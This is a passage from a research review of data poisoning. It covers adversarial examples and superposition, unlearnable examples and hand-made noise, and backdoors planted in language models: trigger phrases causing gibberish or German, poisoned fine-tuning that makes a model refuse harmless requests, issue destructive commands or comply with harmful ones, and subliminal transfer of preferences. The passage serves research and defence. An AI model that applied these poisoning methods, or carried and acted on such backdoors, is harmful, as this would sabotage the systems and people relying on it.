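A more recent explanation is based on how networks store information. The final representation of the 18-layer network used in many of these experiments has only 512 numbers, but the network can sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. It can do this through superposition, which means giving each feature a direction in the 512-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap usually causes little trouble because only a few features are present in any one picture.

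The overlap does affect what the network reads. If $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength in the picture, the network reads

$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the picture's whole representation and each direction has length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of these by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the "cat" reading, as much as a full-strength cat feature, without adding anything that looks like a cat.

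Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features, except for one dip at a particularly regular arrangement. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in a real 18-layer network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a network's internal numbers into individual features. Adversarial pictures activated about 351 features near the end of the network, compared with 126 for clean pictures.

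This could explain why perturbations look like noise. An attack changes many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the feature the attacker is targeting. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their measurements in the real network are indirect and can't show how much superposition contributes.

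Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the perturbations. In a simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix $W_e$ and compares the result with a direction $\mathbf{w}$ for each class, they proved that the best way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is a perturbation

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

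They then ran ordinary attacks that did not use this formula and compared the resulting perturbations with the predicted ones. The cosine between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, while random directions gave about 0. When the network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

The prediction also held in image classifiers, but mainly when Stevinson and colleagues compressed the networks' representations. When they forced CIFAR-10's ten classes through two dimensions, the overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the network's label from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". But this network classified only about 59 per cent of clean pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was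 89 per cent and the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without explicit compression. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Neither paper tests poisons, but their accounts imply different ways to interpret one. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the patterns are in the dataset, and a patient researcher might be able to list them. If the superposition account is right, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Someone who knew the network's feature directions could then fully predict a perturbation that looks arbitrary in the pixels. To predict a poison, they would need to know the directions that the victim network will develop during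 training.

In Stevinson and colleagues' simple networks, features that often occurred together in the data pushed different networks towards the same arrangement. Attacks transferred from one network to another 5 per cent of the time when the features were unrelated, 33 per cent when they came in pairs, and 98 per cent when correlations linked all of them. Victims' networks trained on the same pictures might therefore develop similar overlaps despite different starting weights, which would help explain why poisons made on one network work on another. However, an attacker who perturbs much of the training data may also change the arrangement. The overlaps would be worth measuring in networks trained with and without a targeted poison.

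### What people can see

All of these accounts assume that people can't see the perturbations, which several experiments have tested. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that fool networks, including patterns like television static, and found that people could often anticipate the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers, agreement fell to near chance. Many of these images were also obviously strange, so the results are weak evidence about how people perceive faint changes to ordinary photographs.

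Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied faint perturbations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the class that the perturbation favoured. Their error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was upside down. But the perturbation limit was 32, and some of the effect may have come from the perturbation hiding important details.

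Three further experiments avoided this problem. Each had nearly 400 participants, who had no time limit, and used perturbation limits from 2 to 16. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. Their choices matched the networks' classifications about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation.

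People are therefore not completely blind to these patterns, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that adversarial patterns mean nothing to humans. Veerabadran and colleagues think that both people and networks respond to subtle regularities in natural images. But the effect is small, and the participants' task was much easier than inspecting a poisoned dataset. They knew which class to look for and had two versions to compare, whereas someone checking training data usually has one version of each picture and doesn't know what the attacker wants.

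## Can a learned poison be explained and then rebuilt by hand?

Unlearnable examples are the best test of whether people can explain a learned poison, because the whole dataset is perturbed and a researcher can compare thousands of perturbations. With only one faintly perturbed photograph, a person can do little more than guess what the perturbation favours. If the perturbations on images with the same label share a pattern, the researcher can look for it, make new noise that contains it, and check whether the new noise does the same damage.

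### Searching for noise that ruins a dataset

DeepConfuse (2019) and neural tangent generalization attacks, or NTGA (2021), start from the two-level problem. They look for perturbations $\delta$ such that the model $f^*$ that best fits the perturbed training data does as badly as possible on clean pictures:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathcal{L}(f^*(x),\, y)\big], \qquad f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i)$$

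DeepConfuse trains a surrogate on perturbed pictures for a few steps, adjusts a second network that generates the perturbations, and repeats. NTGA replaces the surrogate's training with a formula that approximates how very wide networks learn. Neither method specifies a pattern or a mechanism, so both produce learned poisons in the strict sense.

Error-minimising noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Unlearnable Examples*, has a simpler objective. The perturbations and the surrogate both lower the loss on the training data:

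$$\min_{\delta}\; \min_{f}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i)$$

Like Witches' Brew, it is a borderline case, because its designers had a mechanism in mind (leaving the network little to learn) but let the optimiser find the pattern.

### A weighted sum is enough

All of these methods can ruin a training set, although Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons seem to have even less in common with error-minimising noise, since they raise a surrogate's loss or push it towards a wrong label. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a shared property by studying the perturbations without the pictures. They gave each perturbation the label of its picture and fitted a linear classifier. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the perturbation's 3,072 numbers, and it chooses the class with the highest sum.

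The linear classifier could fit only 49.9 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which shows that it cannot fit just any data. Yet it fitted every perturbation from DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and class-targeted adversarial poisons, and 91.5 per cent of those from adversarial poisons that only raise the loss. The perturbations are therefore linearly separable, or nearly so, even though linear separability is not part of any of their objectives.

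Yu and colleagues suggest that the perturbations work as shortcuts. A network that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them fails when the grass is missing. In the same way, a network that learns to recognise the perturbations fails on clean pictures, which have none.

A network can rely on barely visible noise instead of a clearly visible dog because faint changes add up, as the weak features did in Tao and colleagues' toy model. Suppose the noise for one class raises or lowers each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by 6, always in the same pattern. A classifier that adds the numbers the pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers gets $3{,}072 \times 6 = 18{,}432$ from the noise. If the picture's own values varied independently with a standard deviation of 60, their contribution would have a standard deviation of only $60\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 3,300. Neighbouring pixels in real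 photographs are similar, so the picture would interfere more than this, but a network can learn filters that cancel out smooth areas.

### Drawing the noise by hand

If shortcuts explain the damage, unoptimised noise should work too, as long as it is easy to separate by class. To test this, Yu and colleagues gave each class a random corner of a many-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for every picture in the class. A flat boundary can easily separate points near different corners. They turned each point into an image by spreading each coordinate over a square of 8 by 8 pixels, then made this noise faint and added it to the picture. The procedure doesn't use the pictures' content or train a network.

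An 18-layer network reached 94.69 per cent accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10, but only 13.54 per cent after training on pictures with the hand-drawn noise. Accuracy was 19.93 per cent with error-minimising noise, 28.77 per cent with DeepConfuse and 33.29 per cent with NTGA. Only the adversarial poisons lowered it further, to 6.25 per cent. The hand-drawn noise also worked on other networks and datasets. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it lowered the accuracy of four network designs from about 80 per cent to between 10.7 and 14.7 per cent.

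Yu and colleagues made the noise for those ImageNet pictures in less than 3 seconds without a graphics processor. Error-minimising noise took more than 28,000 seconds (nearly eight hours) with a graphics processor. They also say that earlier attacks need dozens of hours for ImageNet.

This passes the rebuilding test, because Yu and colleagues turned an explanation into a poison without searching for its effect after training. Their poison did more damage than the two strictly learned poisons, DeepConfuse and NTGA. The perturbation limits differed slightly. The optimised methods usually change no number by more than 8, while the hand-drawn noise is limited to a root-mean-square size of 6, so it can change individual numbers by more than 8. But the noise as a whole is no stronger than the usual limit allows.

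The corners are random, so the noise that stands for "dog" is unrelated to dogs and contains nothing like ears or fur. The explanation is statistical, but it is good enough to make a working copy.

Linear separability is not sufficient on its own, because the noise also needs a suitable spatial form. When Yu and colleagues skipped the squares and generated a separate value for every pixel, the noise was just as easy to separate but no longer worked. Networks trained with the usual random crops and flips kept a high accuracy on clean pictures. The squares make neighbouring pixels alike, as they are in photographs, which probably helps the pattern survive when a crop shifts it by a few pixels.

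### The same effect or the same pattern?

A handmade poison can match a learned one's effect without containing the same pattern. Tests by Liu and colleagues help to show whether two poisons share a pattern, although the team ran them mainly to compare how well different poisons survive changes to the pictures. In one test, converting the poisoned pictures to greyscale before training raised accuracy from 24.82 to 89.15 per cent for error-minimising noise, and from 23.92 to 82.79 per cent for the hand-drawn noise. Accuracy hardly changed for the class-targeted adversarial poisons, going from 19.11 to 19.38 per cent.

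Error-minimising noise and the hand-drawn noise therefore both depend heavily on colour, while the adversarial poisons don't. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarial poisons carry non-robust features of other classes, which random squares could hardly reproduce. The hand-drawn noise seems to be a reasonable copy of error-minimising noise, but it can only substitute for adversarial poisons without working the same way.

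Even the first match, between error-minimising noise and the hand-drawn noise, is imperfect. When Liu and colleagues applied fairly strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, accuracy recovered to 55 per cent for error-minimising noise but only 35 per cent for the hand-drawn noise. The hand-drawn noise's 8-pixel squares are probably too coarse for the compression to remove.

Liu and colleagues also moved perturbations from the training set onto randomly chosen clean test pictures. This is close to the naming test, because it keeps the supposed pattern and changes everything else. If the victim relies on the noise, it should give each picture the label that belongs to its new perturbation. It did so 88 per cent of the time with NTGA, but only about 18 per cent of the time with robust error-minimising noise, a version made to withstand adversarial training. That noise also ruins a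 training set, and a linear model can fit most of it, so its effect must depend on more than a label that the noise carries from picture to picture.

### Other poisons made without a deep network

Several other unlearnable examples start from a guess about what networks learn easily. One-pixel shortcuts change the same pixel in every picture of a class. This is like the bright pixel in Gu and colleagues' backdoor, except that the labels are correct and the test pictures lack the mark. In autoregressive noise, a rule determines the change to each pixel from the changes to its neighbours, and each class has a different rule.

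*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) applies the idea to language and comes closest to getting an explanation from a learned poison. It first optimises changes to texts, then picks out simple word patterns from the results and uses those patterns directly.

Liu and colleagues kept the optimiser but removed the deep network. Their 2026 method trains a linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ on clean pictures and then chooses each perturbation to minimise

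$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\, u\big)$$

The first term makes the label easy to read from the perturbation alone. The second makes the altered picture uninformative by pushing the classifier's output towards $u$, an equal probability for every class. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the first term counts for more. This poison is hand-crafted even though it uses an optimiser, because its designers chose how it should work.

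A search that uses only linear models can find a pattern that ruins much more complicated ones. The pattern took 41 seconds to make for CIFAR-10, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 15 hours for the robust version of that noise. An 18-layer network trained on the poisoned data reached 12.77 per cent accuracy.

Liu and colleagues propose that all unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. They report that, for all eight poisons they tested, networks trained on half-poisoned data lost more accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack than networks trained on clean data. One-step attacks work well on nearly linear models, but a network can be vulnerable to them for other reasons, so this evidence is indirect.

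### Where linear separability falls short

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found a counterexample to the claim that effective poisons must be linearly separable. A linear model fits autoregressive noise worse than it fits clean images, yet the noise is still an effective poison against deep networks.

A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the second pixel changes by the same amount as the first in class A, and by the opposite amount in class B. The perturbations for A are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two classes. But a filter that subtracts one pixel from the other gives 0 for A and 2 or −2 for B, so a network that slides such filters across the picture can easily tell them apart.

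The same work reports that poisoned networks still contain useful features. Low accuracy on clean pictures therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned only the shortcut. The network may also have learned something about dogs but given it too little weight in the final answer.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of poisons in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. They are a different group from the Zhu group that designed the convex polytope attack. The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. It also shows how well a linear model fits the noise alone and how well it fits the poisoned pictures. They propose mutual information as an alternative to linear separability. The stable, game-theoretic and transferable methods are later developments of the optimised approach.

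| Noise added to the training pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Mutual information | Linear fit to noise (%) | Linear fit to pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 0.712 | – | 48.0 |
| Random | 94.11 | 0.675 | – | – |
| Error-minimising | 24.17 | 0.640 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 0.613 | 99.9 | 95.0 |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.94 | 0.629 | 93.0 | 81.5 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 0.562 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
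| Stable error-minimising | 14.78 | 0.575 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Game-theoretic | 12.04 | 0.590 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| Transferable | 11.25 | 0.609 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial | 11.21 | 0.587 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own attack | 9.95 | 0.497 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Autoregressive noise is a clear exception to linear separability. Consistent with the two-pixel example, Zhu and colleagues also found that the noise had almost no effect on networks with two or three layers and no sliding filters. A two-layer network reached 56.75 per cent accuracy with the noise and 56.15 per cent without it.

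Zhu and colleagues also count the adversarial poisons as poorly separable, but their measurements mostly agree with the 91.5 per cent or more that Yu and colleagues reported. The linear model that Zhu and colleagues used fitted 86.5 per cent of the adversarial noise on its own. Their much lower figure of 57.0 per cent comes from fitting whole poisoned pictures, whose content interferes with the fit.

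One reason to prefer the second measurement is that victims train on whole pictures. But a deep network can filter out much of a picture's content in its early layers, so it may easily find noise that a linear model can't. The adversarial poisons seem to work this way, since they barely affected the two-layer network.

Zhu and colleagues raise a further objection, that linear shortcuts alone can't explain why poisoned deep networks do so much worse than poisoned linear models. Across four kinds of poisoned data, their linear models still classified 32 to 37 per cent of clean pictures correctly, while deep networks fell to between 10 and 24 per cent. Linear models reach only 39.1 per cent even when trained on clean data, so they had little accuracy to lose. Still, they lost just 2.5 to 7 points, so the objection has some force.

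One possible answer is that a linear model has to use the same weights for the noise and the content, so it can't detect one without responding to the other. A deep network can learn separate detectors for the noise and make little use of the content. If so, linear separability means that the noise is easy to detect, but the damage also depends on what content the network stops using.

### Does lost information explain the damage?

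Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For variables $A$ and $B$ that each take a few possible values, it is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p$ stands for probability. Suppose a feature in a network is on for half of all pictures and off for the rest, and compare its state for a clean picture with its state for the poisoned version. If the two states always match, each reveals the other completely, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match nine times out of ten, it is 0.53 bits. If they match only half the time, it is 0.

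Zhu and colleagues estimated mutual information for all the features of a trained network together. Estimates for hundreds of numbers at once are unreliable, so they projected the features onto 2,000 random directions, made a simple estimate for each direction and averaged the results. They found that every effective poison lowered mutual information more than random noise did, and concluded that this reduction is the main reason the poisons work.

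To support this, they ranked the poisons by damage and by lost information, and found a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. However, the calculation includes random noise, which does no harm, and their own attack, which they designed to reduce mutual information. Recalculating from their figures gives 0.70 without the random noise and 0.57 without either. With only eight methods left, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

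Two methods fit the pattern least. Among the eight earlier poisons, autoregressive noise causes the greatest loss of information but only moderate damage. The transferable method does almost the most damage, although four of the others cause a greater loss of information.

Lost information still predicts damage better than linear separability does. Zhu and colleagues report that damage has a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the separability of the noise and 0.28 with the separability of the poisoned pictures. But seven of the nine kinds of noise are more than 92 per cent separable, so ranking them by separability depends mostly on tiny differences.

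Changing how the victim trains is a harder test. Error-minimising noise lowers mutual information by almost the same amount in ordinary training (0.072) and adversarial training (0.073), but accuracy falls by 70 points in ordinary training and by only half a point in adversarial training.

Zhu and colleagues' attack lowers accuracy to 9.95 per cent, about the level of guessing, and mutual information to the lowest value in the table. This doesn't show that one causes the other. The attack makes the features of poisoned pictures more alike within a label and less alike between labels, rather than minimising mutual information directly, and this is also a good way to create a shortcut. A linear model fits 99.9 per cent of the resulting noise, so the shortcut account predicts the attack's success just as well.

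They came closer to a causal test by adding a penalty on mutual information to two existing methods. With the penalty, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy to 15.62 per cent instead of 24.17, and adversarial poisons lowered it to 10.01 instead of 11.21. But error-minimising noise with the penalty still did less damage than the original adversarial poisons, despite a greater loss of information.

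Zhu and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how the features are distributed, that an upper bound on the error for clean pictures rises as mutual information falls. A higher bound allows a larger error but doesn't guarantee one.

Lost information seems more likely to be a consequence of the shortcut. If a network's features follow the noise, its features for a poisoned picture will contain less information about the picture underneath. This would explain why shortcuts and lost information usually occur together, and it would also apply to autoregressive noise, a shortcut that a linear model can't learn.

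### Victims that start from trained weights

A network should be most likely to learn a shortcut when it hasn't yet learned to recognise anything else. Most of the experiments so far trained networks from random weights, but in practice people often start from a trained network. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by fine-tuning all layers of networks already trained on ImageNet on poisoned CIFAR-10.

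The protection mostly failed. The fine-tuned 18-layer network reached 84.10 per cent accuracy with clean data and 61.82 per cent with error-minimising noise, compared with 16.42 per cent for that noise when training started from random weights. With the hand-drawn noise, accuracy was 54.20 per cent after fine-tuning and 13.54 per cent from random weights. The game-theoretic method was an exception for this network, which it held to 23.17 per cent, but a 50-layer network reached 71.42 per cent against it. The poisons gradually became effective again as Li and colleagues replaced more of the trained layers with random ones.

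Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze parts of a pretrained network to test which layers matter. With the last two of the network's four blocks frozen, autoregressive noise held accuracy to 12.41 per cent. With the first two frozen, accuracy was 79.27 per cent, not far below the 90.54 per cent for clean data. NTGA showed a similar contrast. A victim network apparently has to adapt its early layers to detect these patterns, and layers already trained on ordinary photographs detect them poorly. This supports the shortcut account by showing roughly where in the network the shortcut forms.

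Li and colleagues then designed a poison for pretrained victims. Their program makes one perturbation per class and trains a surrogate normally on perturbed pictures with their true labels. It then adds the "cat" perturbation to a picture of a dog, for example, and adjusts the perturbation until the surrogate classifies the picture as a cat. The perturbation therefore has to override the picture's content, as a backdoor trigger does, rather than just be easier to learn. The fine-tuned 18-layer network reached only 14.40 per cent accuracy on this data.

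The hand-drawn noise does not match that result, so these perturbations are a harder test of whether a learned poison can be rebuilt by hand. Li and colleagues chose the mechanism but needed an optimiser to find a pattern strong enough to carry it out. Someone could analyse these perturbations as Yu and colleagues analysed the earlier ones, and try to draw noise by hand that also overrides what a pretrained network has learned.

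The shortcuts also depend on the task. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained networks to do several tasks with the same pictures, including dividing them into regions and estimating distances, in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* Error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and one-pixel shortcuts did little harm. This makes sense if the noise reveals a class label, because the label helps little in estimating how far away a wall is.

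Ye and colleagues have their own explanation of how the poisons work. They found that slightly changing the weights in one layer usually affects the training loss less in poisoned networks, so training would tend to move those weights less. This too could be a result of the shortcut, since a network that already fits its data almost perfectly has little loss left to reduce. The adversarial poisons didn't show this effect, which is further evidence that they work differently.

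### From a whole dataset to a single target

Shortcuts can't easily explain the standard targeted attack. The target is an unaltered picture, so it lacks the noise a shortcut depends on. Most of the training data is usually clean too, and Yu and colleagues found that their noise, like Fowl and colleagues' poisons, can't undo what a network learns from clean data, even when only a tenth of the data is clean.

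Liu and colleagues explain this with gradients. They found that the average gradient of the poisoned pictures is nearly at right angles to that of the clean ones. If $\alpha$ is the share of poisoned pictures and $\eta$ is the step size, one short training step changes the loss on clean data, $\mathcal{L}_c$, by about

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_c\|^2$$

The poisoned pictures make each step smaller without changing its direction with respect to the clean data. A targeted poison needs a gradient that changes the network's answer to a clean picture. A gradient at right angles to the average clean gradient could still affect one particular target, but there is no reason to expect that effect from a method that only creates shortcuts.

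A handmade shortcut could probably reproduce self-concealment, the targeted attack in which Huang and colleagues altered every bird picture to hide one bird. Yu and colleagues added their hand-drawn noise to every picture in one class and left the other nine classes alone. The network then recognised only 2.7 per cent of clean test pictures from that class, but 94.7 per cent from the others. Noise like this would hide the chosen bird, but it would also hide nearly every other bird, which an accuracy check would easily reveal.

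The poison budget can be small if the class is small. Zhu and colleagues perturbed one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, or 1 per cent of the training data. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy on that class from 88 to 8 per cent, while autoregressive noise had no harmful effect. The successful poisons had to cover all of the class's training pictures and affected the whole class, unlike those of *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*.

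To rebuild a standard targeted attack by hand, someone would need to find a pattern that the target already contains and that could be added to a few hundred dog images without making them look like the target. They could compare many sets of learned poisons made for the same target, describe what the perturbations share, and generate new noise from that description alone. The new noise would have to work on freshly trained networks and affect that target more than other birds. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this. Feature collision is the closest handmade equivalent, but it is unreliable against networks trained from scratch.

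## Does the distinction hold for language models?

Most of the poisons described so far depend on changes too faint for people to see, and text has no equivalent. A pixel value can go from 120 to 123 without anyone noticing. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. An attacker therefore has to write readable text, write text that looks odd, or choose which ordinary texts the model trains on.

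The distinction between hand-crafted and learned poisons still holds under these conditions. But researchers have also found training data for language models that is as hard to interpret as any learned poison, although nobody designed or optimised it.

### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models while training them from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The resulting model should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish.

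Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models need more training text, so each model got about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They then compared the perplexity of each model's writing, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

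The 250 documents supplied 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The poison's share fell more than twentyfold, but the attack stayed equally strong. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share hardly does. They point to evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. It probably also helps that the trigger appears nowhere outside the poisoned documents, so the clean text contains nothing that contradicts the poison. The bright pixel in the digit images of Gu and colleagues had the same advantage.

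Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

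The experiments tested only simple behaviours, and the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion weights. They don't show whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

In every poisoned document, the phrase comes before nonsense, so anyone who reads a few can describe the pattern, predict what the model will do and write more documents that work the same way. But a reader can't tell from the documents why 250 of them are enough and 100 are not, a threshold that was found by experiment.

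### Learning which examples to poison

Learned poisons are harder to make for text than for images. A gradient can show which way to move a word's internal representation, but usually no word has the representation it points to. A program can instead try replacement tokens one at a time and keep those that help. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues studied hidden poisons for natural language processing (NLP) models in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021). Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who used gradients to make a language model learn its response to a particular prompt without including that prompt in the training data. This is probably the nearest equivalent in language to the attack in *MetaPoison*.

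In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) study an attack that doesn't rewrite text. The attacker has already fixed the trigger, the unwanted response and the number of poisoned examples, and chooses only which requests to poison from a pool of ordinary ones. Researchers usually pick these requests at random, assuming that the choice makes little difference.

The choice of requests makes a large difference, but finding the best set is hard. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose 9 requests from 900, and the only sure way to test a set is to fine-tune a model on it. Muhamed and colleagues tested 500 random sets this way, then trained a small language model to predict from a set's text how well it would work. They used this model to score 500,000 new sets and tested ten of them, mostly those with the highest scores. They then added the results to the small model's training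 data and repeated the process.

They tried this on three backdoors in an open model with 8 billion weights. In the smaller experiment, the attacker had two to five poisoned examples and the victim had 100 or 200 clean ones. The table shows how often the trigger produced the unwanted response. The influence estimate predicts the effect of each example separately, then adds up the predictions.

| How the attacker chose the examples | Refusing harmless requests (%) | Giving a destructive command (%) | Agreeing to harmful requests (%) |
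|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | 4 | 39 | 28 |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39 | 76 | 52 |
| Influence estimate, 1,500 tests | 58 | 68 | 41 |
| Learned scorer, 1,500 tests | 72 | 92 | 67 |

The scorer also worked through a commercial fine-tuning service, on a model with a trillion weights. With two poisoned examples and 200 tests, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 16 per cent for random pairs.

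These results need not contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisons that had some effect, so any change can determine whether the attack works. When they doubled the clean data and trained on all of it at once, their attack stopped working. With the same data in ordinary small batches, it still succeeded up to 71 per cent of the time in individual runs.

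### What the chosen examples have in common

This attack combines a hand-crafted mechanism with a learned choice of requests. A reader can see the trigger and the response, and so can predict what the model will do. Muhamed and colleagues can only partly explain why one set of requests works far better than another.

For the backdoor that refuses harmless requests, effective sets tended to contain short, open-ended requests to describe or summarise something. Such requests normally get long answers, and Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the unwanted response can plausibly replace the whole answer. One request, to describe the significance of the Earth, appeared in most of the top-ranked sets. The best sets also covered varied subjects, such as astronomy, literature and current events. For the destructive command, short factual questions worked better, so the most effective kind of request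 seems to depend on how the request relates to the response.

The researchers present these as qualitative observations and did not test them by choosing requests by hand. They partly tested the role of variety by adding a penalty for similar examples to an influence estimate. In the larger version of the experiment, this raised success on the refusal backdoor to 76 per cent, close to the learned scorer's 80. On the command backdoor it reached only 49 per cent, compared with the learned scorer's 69. Variety therefore explains much more of the learned scorer's success on the refusal backdoor than on the command backdoor.

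The examples also depend on one another. Muhamed and colleagues built a refusal set one example at a time, testing every possible addition. Success was 0 per cent with two examples, 33 per cent with three and 76 per cent with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49 per cent together, and four copies of the best one reached 0 per cent. The image poisons in *MetaPoison*, by contrast, seemed to act separately. Some of the sudden rise may come from how the test counts success, since a model's most likely answer changes only when the unwanted response becomes more likely than the normal one. But that can't explain why four copies of the best example never succeeded.

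People may still find a simpler rule for what makes a set strong. A linear model that used the victim's internal representations of the requests ranked the sets about as well as the text-based scorer, so a set's strength may depend on fairly simple properties, even if nobody has yet described them in words. *Make Text Unlearnable* identified word patterns in optimised texts, which shows that such descriptions are sometimes possible.

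### Preferences in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning.

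Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated this with 100,000 lists per teacher. When asked about an animal they loved, students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat in 42 per cent of answers, and students of a teacher that hated cats did so in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The students had apparently picked up the subject of cats from the numbers, but not the teacher's feelings about them. But this varies by subject. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time if their teacher loved it, and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

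The effect can also appear in generated images. Amjith and colleagues used the students as the part of an image generator that interprets prompts, and left the rest unchanged. When prompts mentioned a loved animal without saying which kind, students of the cat-loving teacher raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 percentage points.

The effect could occur by accident whenever one model trains on another's output, or an attacker could use it deliberately. In either case, the teacher just continues the lists of numbers, and training on them affects students even though no one searched for numbers with a particular effect.

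### Why the starting weights matter

The preference transfers only if the student starts from the same model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* as showing that one small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

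A short calculation shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the training prompts change with the weights. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

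$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

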